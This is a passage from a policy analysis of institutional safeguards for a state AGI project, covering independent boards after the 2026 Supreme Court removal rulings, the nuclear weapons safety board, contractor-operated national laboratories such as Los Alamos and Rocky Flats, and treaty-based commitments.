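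In the Yucca Mountain case, Garland similarly objected that judges had no basis for second-guessing the commission about what $11 million could achieve. The safety report suggests he underestimated what the money could do, but his general worry is reasonable. A judge deciding whether an AI test was adequate would have to settle technical questions on which specialists disagree, perhaps in a lawsuit brought by a rival company that would profit from delay. The strong draft mostly leaves judges with simpler questions, such as whether the Director published every result on the list and whether 30 days have passed.

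## Independent boards with staggered terms

Congress has usually left technical questions, such as whether a safety test was good enough, to specialists rather than judges. When it wanted to limit the president's influence over those specialists, it often put them on a board with staggered terms. A new president then inherits a board that earlier presidents chose and can replace its members only gradually.

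Until June 2026, the law also barred the president from removing many board members without cause. The Supreme Court then ruled that Congress could not give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The ruling probably covers most other boards that regulate private companies. Their members still have fixed terms, but a fixed term gives much less protection if the president can end it at any time.

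### How long a president has to wait

If a board has n seats and each term lasts T years, one seat opens every T/n years. A president who needs m more supporters for a majority waits up to

m × T/n years

if the seats that open belong to opponents.

On a board with five seats and staggered five-year terms, a seat opens every year. A president who starts with two supporters needs one more for a majority and waits a year at most. One who starts with no supporters needs three and could wait three years.

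The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so one term expires every two years. A president needs four supporters on the board for a majority. Starting with two could mean waiting four years for the others, and starting with none could mean waiting eight years, or two full presidential terms.

A president waits longer for a majority if supporters' terms end first, because replacing a supporter adds no votes. In the worst case, the president has to fill a majority of the seats, even after starting only one vote short. That takes up to three years on the five-seat board and eight at the Federal Reserve.

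A committee of 12, made up of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and five presidents of regional reserve banks, sets interest rates, so a majority of the governors could not control them alone. A U.S. president who relied on scheduled openings would need to fill all seven governors' seats to have a majority of the committee, which could take 14 years.

Board members often leave before their terms end. At the Federal Reserve, a replacement serves only the rest of the departing governor's term, so the seat opens once when the governor resigns and again when the original term expires. Lisa Cook, for example, joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term and then received a full term ending in 2038, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

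Suppose each of the seven governors has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year. That adds 0.7 openings a year to the scheduled 0.5, for a total of 1.2. A president who starts with two supporters and needs two more would wait about 1.7 years on average if everyone who left was an opponent. If governors left at random, the average would be about 2.6 years. Real departures aren't random, since a governor who dislikes the president can wait for the next president before leaving.

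Custom can further shorten a new president's wait for a majority. In January 2025 the FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as outgoing chairs customarily do. Donald Trump then needed the Senate to confirm only one more Republican to have a majority. He dismissed both remaining Democrats in March anyway. Since he was about to control the votes, the main effect was to remove two people who could read the commission's internal documents and publish dissents.

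*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) argues that party polarization limits what independent boards with staggered terms can achieve. If commissioners reliably vote with their party, an agency may resist a new president until the majority changes, and then follow the president closely. Staggered terms would then delay political control without preventing it. A delay of a year or two might protect a test already under way, but not a program that takes decades.

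### Humphrey's Executor and its end

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who was two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

Roosevelt had reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had described the power to remove executive officers in sweeping terms. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power, because the agency helped Congress by investigating industries (a "quasi-legislative" function) and helped the courts by recommending remedies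 (a "quasi-judicial" one).

Within weeks, the House relied on the decision to add similar protection to a bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

Later decisions undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* without overruling it. The Court held that suing people who break the law and writing detailed rules under a statute are both executive work. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 it rejected an arrangement in which officials who were removable only for cause could remove other officials only for cause. In 2020 it refused to let Congress protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from removal without cause.

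In his letters to the two FTC commissioners, Trump said that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any fault. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who needs officers to help use it. He reasoned that because these officers use the president's power, the president must be able to dismiss them to remain responsible for what they do. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the executive departments. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, so he concluded that its members exercise executive power and that the president may dismiss them at will.

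Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not address this kind of removal. She read the House's 1789 debate as being about whether the president could remove officers at all, not whether Congress could limit that power. She also argued that Congress had relied on the Court's promise that such limits were lawful when it built much of the modern government.

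In the majority's view, this reliance did not deserve protection because independent agencies, though insulated from presidents, are still subject to politics and often just answer to Congress instead. This view has some basis, since AEI reports that members of Congress have told agency leaders, "You belong to us. Remember that and you'll be alright."

Sotomayor is right about the practical effect on boards, whoever is right about 1789. A president can cut a long term short, and can defeat a rule that reserves seats for the other party by dismissing everyone in those seats. The Court explained in *Cook* that without removal protection, the end date of a term is only the latest date on which a member must leave. Sotomayor warned that a president could reduce a whole commission to its chair. This had nearly happened already at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's examples of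 an agency that its founders tried hard to protect. It was down to a single commissioner by the end of the summer of 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with statutory protection since January 2025. Members of at least eight agencies sued. Most of this happened while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, because the Supreme Court let important dismissals take effect during the litigation.

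This supports an argument in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (Devins, 2026) that ordinary politics matters more than an agency's design or the Court's removal doctrine. Congress could have defended its agencies by refusing to confirm replacements or by attaching conditions to spending bills, but it mostly acquiesced.

### Powers without independence

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad authority to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them. Presidents now have that authority and can coordinate its use across agencies. A company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a new rule from another.

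Congress could pass a law taking the powers back, but Gorsuch expected a president to veto it, so Congress would probably need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

When the Supreme Court finds a clause protecting officials from removal unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. A board that Congress made powerful because it was independent would then keep its powers after losing its independence. The founding statute could guard against this by specifying what happens if a court strikes out the protection. For example, the board's power to approve risky work might lapse, and the work would need a new vote in Congress.

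In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect judges on specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also did not address inferior officers, who work under a more senior official and whom a department head may appoint. An 1886 decision allows Congress to protect some of them, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks *Slaughter* could be used to argue against that protection and against protections for civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language on the president's subordinates was "extraordinarily broad."

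Career staff often run the tests and write the reports. If they also lose their protection, an administration could change a board's work without replacing its members.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to protect Lisa Cook's seat on the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 a housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board by claiming two homes as her main residence. Trump demanded her resignation less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online. Five days later he announced that he had fired her for cause.

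He already had two first-term appointees among the governors and a third seat to fill after an early resignation. Filling Cook's seat would have given him a fourth appointee, and therefore a majority, years earlier than the staggered terms would have allowed.

The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment of what counts as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity was enough. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the threshold for cause is substantial and depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The key test is whether the allegation shows that the governor is unfit for office or is merely an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable.

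The Court decided the case on procedure. Before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, provide some way to respond and set a deadline. A social media post did not meet these requirements. The Court also held that judges may keep a governor in office while a lawsuit continues, which matters because back pay years later would not preserve a board's independence. But it did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again with proper notice.

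The majority relied on history to explain why the Federal Reserve may keep a protection that the FTC may not. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control. The president appointed only five of the second bank's 25 directors. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as their successor and concluded that the founders did not want political interference in monetary policy.

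Justice Clarence Thomas would have held the protection unconstitutional, and argued that the early banks, unlike the Federal Reserve, did not regulate. Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but her *Slaughter* dissent asked why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. Three other dissenters in *Cook* objected mainly to the Court saying so much so early in the case.

A new safety board seems unlikely to qualify for this exception, since no comparable institution existed in the 1790s. Congress probably could not get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, either. The majority warned that its decision did not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

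### Independence on paper and in practice

Central banks also provide the best evidence on whether legal independence changes what an institution does, because nearly every country has one. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and limits on lending to the government. Industrial countries with stronger legal independence had lower inflation, but the legal scores did not predict inflation among developing countries.

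Cukierman and his coauthors then counted how often each central bank changed its governor. In Argentina, governors lasted about 13 months on average. They treated more than about one change every four or five years as a sign of weak independence, since at that rate governors probably leave when governments do. In developing countries, this measure did predict inflation. Where governments were willing to ignore the law, it was apparently a poor guide to a bank's actual independence.

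The link could also run the other way. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later studied 137 countries and found that high inflation makes governors more likely to lose their jobs. Adam Posen argued that legal independence and low inflation may both result from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and has enough political influence to oppose it. If he is right, granting a central bank legal independence would achieve little in a country without such a financial sector.

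Turkey shows how quickly practice can change. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, largely over interest rates, while the bank's statute still described it as autonomous. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022, although energy prices and the pandemic also contributed.

The Federal Reserve had much the same legal protection under Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker. Richard Nixon pressed Burns for easy money before the 1972 election, while Volcker raised interest rates sharply after 1979. The difference came mostly from the people in charge and what the public would tolerate.

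Custom can also protect officials who have no legal protection from removal. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Gorsuch points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute never had a removal clause, but its members generally kept their independence for decades. This protection requires no legislation, but a president willing to break the custom can end it immediately.

The length of a new board's terms is weak evidence of its independence. Better evidence is how long members of similar boards have actually served, and whether any kept their jobs after defying a president.

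### What Congress can still build

Congress can no longer rely on removal protection for a board that regulates companies, but it can still use several other features. The table's assessments of legal doubt are rough because few of these features have come before the Court since *Slaughter*.

| Feature | What it does | How a hostile president can respond | Legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum or supermajority rule | Stops a depleted or one-party board from acting | Leave seats empty, if inaction is useful | Low |
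| Holdover rule | Lets members stay until successors arrive | Dismiss them, or keep compliant ones and nominate nobody | Low, but it no longer prevents dismissal |
| Party balance | Reserves some seats for the other party | Dismiss those members and leave their seats empty | Moderate, since it limits whom a president may choose |
| Qualifications | Rules out unqualified allies | Choose a qualified ally | Low, unless very few people qualify |
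| Advisory status | Leaves the final decision to an official who answers to the president | Ignore the advice | Moderate if members also have removal protection |
| Public reporting | Tells Congress and voters when officials ignore the board | Withhold information or classify it | Low for ordinary reports |
| Appointment by someone other than the president | Takes the choice of members away from the president | Order the appointing official to replace them, or challenge the arrangement in court | High if the board has executive power |

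The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. It suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote, so that a board split three to two in favor of the president's party could not act without at least one vote from the other party.

A supermajority rule protects a board better if it requires a fixed number of votes rather than a share of the members in office. Suppose a five-member board needs the votes of four-fifths of its members in office. If the president dismisses the two members who oppose him, the other three can approve anything unanimously. If the rule requires four votes however many members are in office, the three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a fourth. The president usually can't fill the gap with temporary members, because the general law on acting officials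 excludes most boards of this kind.

Quorum rules also let a president stop a board's work. Trump's dismissal of one member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left it without a quorum for most of the year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, even though nobody was dismissed, and thousands of cases piled up. A quorum rule therefore protects the public only where risky work needs the board's approval to proceed.

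Congress could also require a president to explain a dismissal in advance, as it did for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. The president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that Trump had probably broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. After *Slaughter*, a president might argue that the waiting period is unconstitutional.

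The safest way to keep members independent of the president may be to give them less power. In *Slaughter*, the Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, and repeated an earlier distinction between investigating for Congress and enforcing the law. The Government Accountability Office is one such agency. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him without Congress. But in 1986 the Court ruled that he could not make binding decisions on budget cuts, because officials whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

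The boundary is still unclear for investigative bodies outside Congress. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies that *Slaughter* is likely to bring under presidential control, even though its main job is to find the causes of chemical accidents. A board that only tested AI systems and reported the results would raise the same question. Putting the board inside Congress would reduce the legal risk, but the executive might then deny it access to secret laboratories.

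### A safety board for the nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has faced that problem for more than thirty years. It oversees safety at the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons, and at some of the sites where the department stores the waste. For decades the department and its predecessors had both run these facilities and judged whether they were safe. By the late 1980s, reactors had been shut down for safety problems and several sites were badly contaminated. Congress no longer trusted that arrangement and created the board in 1988.

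The board has five seats with staggered five-year terms, so one seat should open each year. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, at most three may belong to one party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors. The statute does not limit the president's power to remove members, so *Slaughter* changed little for them.

The board cannot order the department to do anything, and it issues no licenses or fines. It can review designs, investigate accidents, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. Its main power is to send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which starts a public exchange:

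1. The board publishes the recommendation, and the Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part.
2. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and publish the reasons.
3. If the Secretary accepts it, the department must produce a plan for carrying it out.
4. If the Secretary decides that the plan is impracticable because of its cost, or would interfere with weapons production, the president and Congress must receive a report.

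When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who makes the decision. Like Britain's Climate Change Committee, the board relies on a requirement that officials respond publicly to its advice. This suits a weapons program because the elected government keeps the final decision on national security but can't quietly ignore a warning.

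The process has affected the department's decisions. In 2010 an engineer at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, told the board that managers had removed him from a waste treatment project for raising safety concerns. The board investigated and reported in 2011 that the project's safety culture was flawed. The department disputed some of the findings but accepted the board's recommendation. In 2012 it halted construction on parts of the plant to work on technical problems, some of which the board had raised earlier. The board had no power to order the halt, and other critics had also pressed for it, but the board's findings made the problems much harder to dismiss.

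The board needs access to do its work, and in May 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order limiting that access. The order treated "the public" the board protects as people outside the sites, which cast doubt on the board's role in protecting workers. It also excluded some lower-hazard facilities, allowed officials to withhold draft documents, and restricted what contractors could tell the board without the department's approval.

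The board objected and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress amended the statute to require prompt and unfettered access and to make clear that the board's work covers employees. The department revised its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on sharing information. The dispute took almost four years to settle, and the board would probably have lost it without allies in Congress. A similar board for a state AGI project would need its access rights spelled out from the start, including access to unfinished test results and to contractors' staff.

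The board has also faced threats from its own leaders. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, whom Trump had chosen from among the existing members, privately proposed that the administration abolish it, arguing that the department no longer needed this kind of oversight. News of the proposal leaked, the other members opposed it, and Congress kept the board. In 2018 Sullivan's acting successor proposed a reorganization with large staff cuts, which Congress blocked.

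Vacancies have been harder to resist because they can arise without a proposal that anyone could oppose. By early 2025 only two of the five seats were filled, one short of a quorum, and one of those two members' terms was due to end that October. The board's inspectors stayed at the weapons sites and kept publishing their weekly reports.

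## Laboratories run by contractors

The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons sites, but companies and universities run nearly all of them and employ most of the staff. A president can dismiss a safety board but not a physicist at Los Alamos, because the physicist works for the contractor that runs the laboratory.

The model dates from the Second World War, when the army needed scientists for the atomic bomb and government pay and hiring rules made them hard to recruit. Contractors could hire more freely, and protection from political turnover was mostly a side effect of using them.

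### Who decides what

Officials call such a site government-owned and contractor-operated. Many research sites are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category for organizations that do long-term research an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not do as effectively. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41, including 16 sponsored by the Department of Energy. An FFRDC may see sensitive government plans and companies' confidential data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, tell its sponsor what it is doing, and not use its access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts.

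The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, limits the agreement to five years but allows renewals of up to five years after a review. At the Department of Energy, the operating contract itself serves as the agreement, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024). Renewals can continue for decades, as at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has operated under the same contract since 1964.

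The operator can't spend the laboratory's budget as it likes. Congress appropriates money to the department, whose officials then authorize particular work in writing, with a scope and a cost limit. In 2014 Congress ordered a review of the department's 17 laboratories. The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), which carried it out, wrote that the government is supposed to decide "what" a laboratory should achieve and the contractor "how."

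The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. The fee may be fixed, or the department may award it after grading the year's performance. The commission found that award fees averaged at most 1.76% of a laboratory's budget from the department, but the operator of Los Alamos could earn 3.17%, or $63.4 million a year.

### What a hostile administration can still do

In February 2025 the new administration dismissed about 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and reinstated most of them within days. The scientists and engineers at the weapons laboratories kept their jobs because they were not federal employees. The model leaves the federal officials who supervise the contractors less protected than the laboratory staff, and some of those officials were among the people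 dismissed.

Contractor operation gives much less protection against budget cuts. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) spent $31.8 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2025, of which $31.3 billion was federal money, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. An administration that can't dismiss a laboratory's staff can still stop funding their work, and the contractor will then have to dismiss them. This can happen even when nobody is hostile to the laboratory. In February 2024 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 530 people, some 8% of its staff, because it did not know how much Congress would provide for a mission to bring back rocks from Mars.

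The department also has some control over who works at its laboratories. It approves the director and other "key personnel" named in the contract. Under a standard clause and with the energy secretary's approval, it can make the contractor take people off the work if it considers them incompetent, careless or insubordinate, or thinks keeping them on would harm the department's mission. Staff who handle secrets need a security clearance, which the government can withdraw.

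Reorganizing a contractor-run laboratory is harder than reorganizing an ordinary agency, but it is possible. In December 2025 the Department of Energy renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The same month, the White House budget director announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that a consortium of universities runs for the National Science Foundation. In February 2026 the center was still on the government's list of FFRDCs, with the same operator.

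An administration can also replace the operator when the contract runs out. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Department of Energy to open every FFRDC contract to competition unless the secretary granted a waiver and explained why. According to Gallo, the department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department also said that most new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. A president who wants a friendlier operator could therefore spend much of a term getting one, unless the contract is about to end or the government pays to end it early.

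Because the government owns the laboratories' buildings, it can also weaken the laboratories by not repairing them, which takes longer but requires no announcement. The department's laboratory facilities are 46 years old on average, close to the end of their planned life.

### Los Alamos under three operators

The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos in 1943, and its officers signed the contract without knowing what the laboratory would build. The university handled hiring, pay and purchasing, while the army controlled the site and the purpose. The university remained the sole operator until 2006, under twelve U.S. presidents.

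Security and management failures ended that arrangement. In 2000 two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing and later turned up behind a photocopier. In 2002 the laboratory dismissed two investigators who were looking into theft and misuse of its funds. The energy secretary announced in 2003 that other organizations could compete for the contract.

In 2004, before the competition finished, a laser partly blinded a student, and the laboratory reported that two classified disks were missing. Its director halted nearly all work. According to Gallo, the shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed.

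In December 2005 the department chose Los Alamos National Security, a company formed by the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses. The company took over in June 2006 and could earn a much larger fee than the university had earned alone. The legal employer, the pension arrangements and many senior managers changed, while the site, the weapons mission and most of the staff stayed the same. The new director had come from Lawrence Livermore, the other weapons design laboratory, which the University of California also ran.

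Companies with industrial experience were supposed to improve safety. But in August 2011, technicians in the plutonium facility placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and release a lethal burst of radiation. Nobody was hurt. Many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents left around that time. In June 2013 the director paused the facility's main work, which the laboratory restarted in stages over more than three years.

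The pause is encouraging evidence that a dangerous project can be stopped. The director worked for a company with tens of millions of dollars in fees at stake, and the pause lasted even though the weapons program needed the building. But it came almost two years after the technicians' mistake, and the company had allowed the problem to develop.

In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The chairman of a congressional hearing put the cost at $500 million (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE for the 21st Century*, 2017). The Department of Energy withheld about $57 million of that year's fee from the company that ran Los Alamos, roughly a ninth of the cost, and taxpayers paid for most of the rest.

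The department held another competition, and in 2018 it gave the contract to Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Reporters asked how much would change. The site and mission again stayed the same, and most of the staff stayed on under a new employer. The government had now held two competitions because it was dissatisfied with an operator that included the University of California, and both times the university was part of the winning team.

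Los Alamos has been very durable, but it is hard to say how much the contracts contributed. Democrats and Republicans both wanted nuclear weapons throughout the period, and New Mexico's senators defended the laboratory's budget. The contracts probably kept specialists together while the government punished their managers, whereas an agency in similar trouble might have lost both.

### Twenty years of the same complaint

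Three official reviews between 1995 and 2015 concluded that the government was no longer leaving the "how" to its contractors.

The first was the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), for which a task force under Robert Galvin of Motorola studied ten of the laboratories. It reported that contractor operation had turned into something close to government operation. Each new official wanted to add value by adding oversight, and Congress encouraged this. An appendix listed about forty anecdotes of excessive supervision.

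Galvin's group proposed handing most of the laboratories to one or more nonprofit corporations. Trustees appointed by the president for staggered terms would choose the managers, Congress would fund the laboratories for several years at a time, and the department would become a customer. The government would remain liable for past nuclear work. The members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories.

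The proposal combined three kinds of insulation, and Congress did not adopt it. The task force was also more confident in the proposal than its case justified. Its estimate that the laboratories could become 20% to 50% more effective came partly from asking people who worked there. The task force listed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board among the bodies that had too much influence and, it complained, ignored costs. Some of the oversight that laboratory managers resented existed because of serious contamination at the weapons plants.

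In 1999, after more security failures, Congress tried a different kind of independence by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration as a partly autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. A congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, reported in 2014 that this had failed. The department and the new agency had overlapping staffs, and it was unclear who was responsible for what. Relations with the contractors had deteriorated from a partnership to an arm's-length and sometimes adversarial relationship.

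Augustine and Mies wanted Congress to put the weapons program firmly under the energy secretary rather than give it more autonomy. They also wanted its director to have the authority to run it. Mies told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the end of the Cold War had left nuclear weapons as "orphans" in both the executive and legislative branches. He thought Congress had been naive to expect an organizational change to fix a cultural problem. This suggests that designers who insulate a program from political leaders also risk losing those leaders' attention.

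The panel also criticized the contractors, mostly for failing to hire top people to manage the sites, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014). The same article describes a dispute over Sandia, the weapons engineering laboratory that Lockheed Martin then ran. Some department officials concluded that Sandia had used federal money to hire a former member of Congress to lobby for an extension of Lockheed's contract. She denied lobbying, and her contract barred it, but the department ordered Sandia to return the money.

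The 2015 commission divided the blame more evenly between the laboratories and the department. It found that some laboratories pursued their own interests without keeping the department informed, and that officials responded by checking individual decisions. After a failure at one laboratory, the department often imposed new rules on all of them. The commission wanted each laboratory to agree on a short annual plan with the department and then be free to carry it out. The department would supervise more closely only those laboratories that abused this freedom.

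Laboratories under the department's Office of Science generally had better relations with it, so the erosion was not universal. The commission also compared contractor-run laboratories with the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one of the 17 run by federal employees. It judged that laboratory's research less consistently productive and suggested that the department consider having a contractor run it. The comparison is weak because only about a tenth of the laboratory's funding supported its own research, and its director also managed a large grants and contracts operation.

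The commission's most useful recommendation for a safety-critical project was to replace award fees with fixed ones. Suppose a contractor can earn $60 million a year, including $40 million for meeting delivery dates and $6 million for safety. A director who stops work for a year to deal with a hazard may cost the company $40 million, while carrying on puts only $6 million at risk unless there is an accident. With a fixed fee of $30 million, the company loses nothing by stopping, though it may still worry about whether its contract will be renewed. NASA had moved the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to a fixed fee about six years earlier, and staff told the commission that the change had reduced bureaucracy.

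The Department of Energy and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission (Ambrose 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). Seven years after the commission's report, an internal NNSA study still recommended ending annual award fees at the big weapons sites because the fees could set the contractor's profits against national security. It also called for ten-year contracts, with an option for the government after five (Leone 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*).

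### Natcast

The National Semiconductor Technology Center was under private management for a much shorter time. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to establish the center as a partnership between government and industry. A committee chosen by the department selected a board, which founded a nonprofit called Natcast in 2023 to run the center. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the department completed an agreement to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

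In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the department would take back Natcast's funding and run the center itself. He accused Natcast of enriching Biden's supporters and cited a Justice Department opinion that its creation was illegal, because an agency may not set up a corporation to do the agency's work unless a law specifically authorizes it. Natcast said it had acted properly, but it depended almost entirely on this funding and soon laid off most of its staff.

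Natcast was not an FFRDC, but its staff also worked for a private employer rather than the government, which is supposedly what protects contractor-operated laboratories. This made little difference because the administration attacked Natcast's funding and legal existence. By contrast, the University of California had existed for 75 years before it took on Los Alamos, so nobody could argue that the army had created it to avoid the rules. The university also had other income, and by the time the government grew unhappy with it, Los Alamos had thousands of employees doing work that no one else could easily take over.

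The timing hurt Natcast as well. The next administration saw it, like the climate nonprofits that received their grants in 2024, as an outgoing government's attempt to move money out of reach. Congress could have prevented the legal argument by authorizing the nonprofit by name in 2022. But even then, Natcast couldn't have counted on surviving a hostile secretary until it had done several years of ordinary work and had some users who would miss it.

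Founders who want to avoid Natcast's legal problem could use an existing FFRDC or ask Congress to approve a new one. A new center under the Defense Department would need an exception, because Congress has barred the department from creating FFRDCs in every annual defense spending bill since 1993. The Department of Energy's laboratories are the obvious hosts for a state AGI project, and they already take part in the Genesis Mission, the department's program to use AI in science.

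### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned it, and Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Fires in 1957 and 1969 released plutonium, and waste leaked into the soil. Secrecy rules kept neighbors from learning much about the fires or the leaks. The Department of Energy, which still judged the safety of its own plants, continued to pay Rockwell performance bonuses.

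In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to the Department of Energy. Rockwell argued that the department had known about its practices and wanted production to continue. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals at both the company and the department, but prosecutors refused, and nobody went to prison.

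Landowners near the plant sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 and settled 26 years later for $375 million. Taxpayers covered the settlement because the government had promised to pay such claims for the contractors. Cleaning up the site cost about another $7 billion.

The indemnity comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Its defenders argue that no sensible company would run a plutonium plant if one accident could bankrupt it, and that victims are more likely to be compensated if the Treasury pays. Both points are reasonable, but a contractor that does not pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. In 1988 Congress allowed the department to fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but it exempted several nonprofit operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos. Congress ended the exemption in 2005 and capped a nonprofit's fines in any year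 at its fee for that year.

A contractor running a state AGI project would probably ask for a similar indemnity, and secrecy would make its conduct just as hard for outsiders to judge. The government could agree to compensate victims while keeping the right to recover a large fixed sum from a contractor that hid a test result or ignored an order to stop. It would also have to put in writing which official can give that order. Rockwell and the department could each blame the other, because the department wanted production and Rockwell ran the plant. An AI contractor would have the same excuse as Rockwell if officials pressed it by telephone to meet a deadline but left the written safety rules unchanged.

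The people who test a system need a different employer from the people who build it. If one contractor employs both, the testers' manager has to protect a contract that the department may not renew, and the department can get the contractor to remove a troublesome tester without dismissing anyone itself. A separate testing laboratory with its own contract would avoid both problems, as long as the officials who want the system finished do not also decide whether to renew that contract.

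## Treaty obligations

A treaty involves foreign governments in a program, and a new president can't dismiss them. They can object when the program changes, send inspectors, or stop cooperating. A separate testing laboratory, by contrast, would still answer to the same government as the builders. But a treaty gives little protection if a country can leave easily and loses little by leaving.

### From a signature to a duty

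In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, as Mulligan (2018) explains in *International Law and Agreements*. Congress approves some of these by ordinary statute, and presidents make others alone. Both kinds bind the United States under international law.

An executive agreement is easy to join and rejoin because it doesn't need a Senate vote. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and Donald Trump withdrew. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again in the first weeks of his second term, and the second exit took effect on January 27, 2026 (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025).

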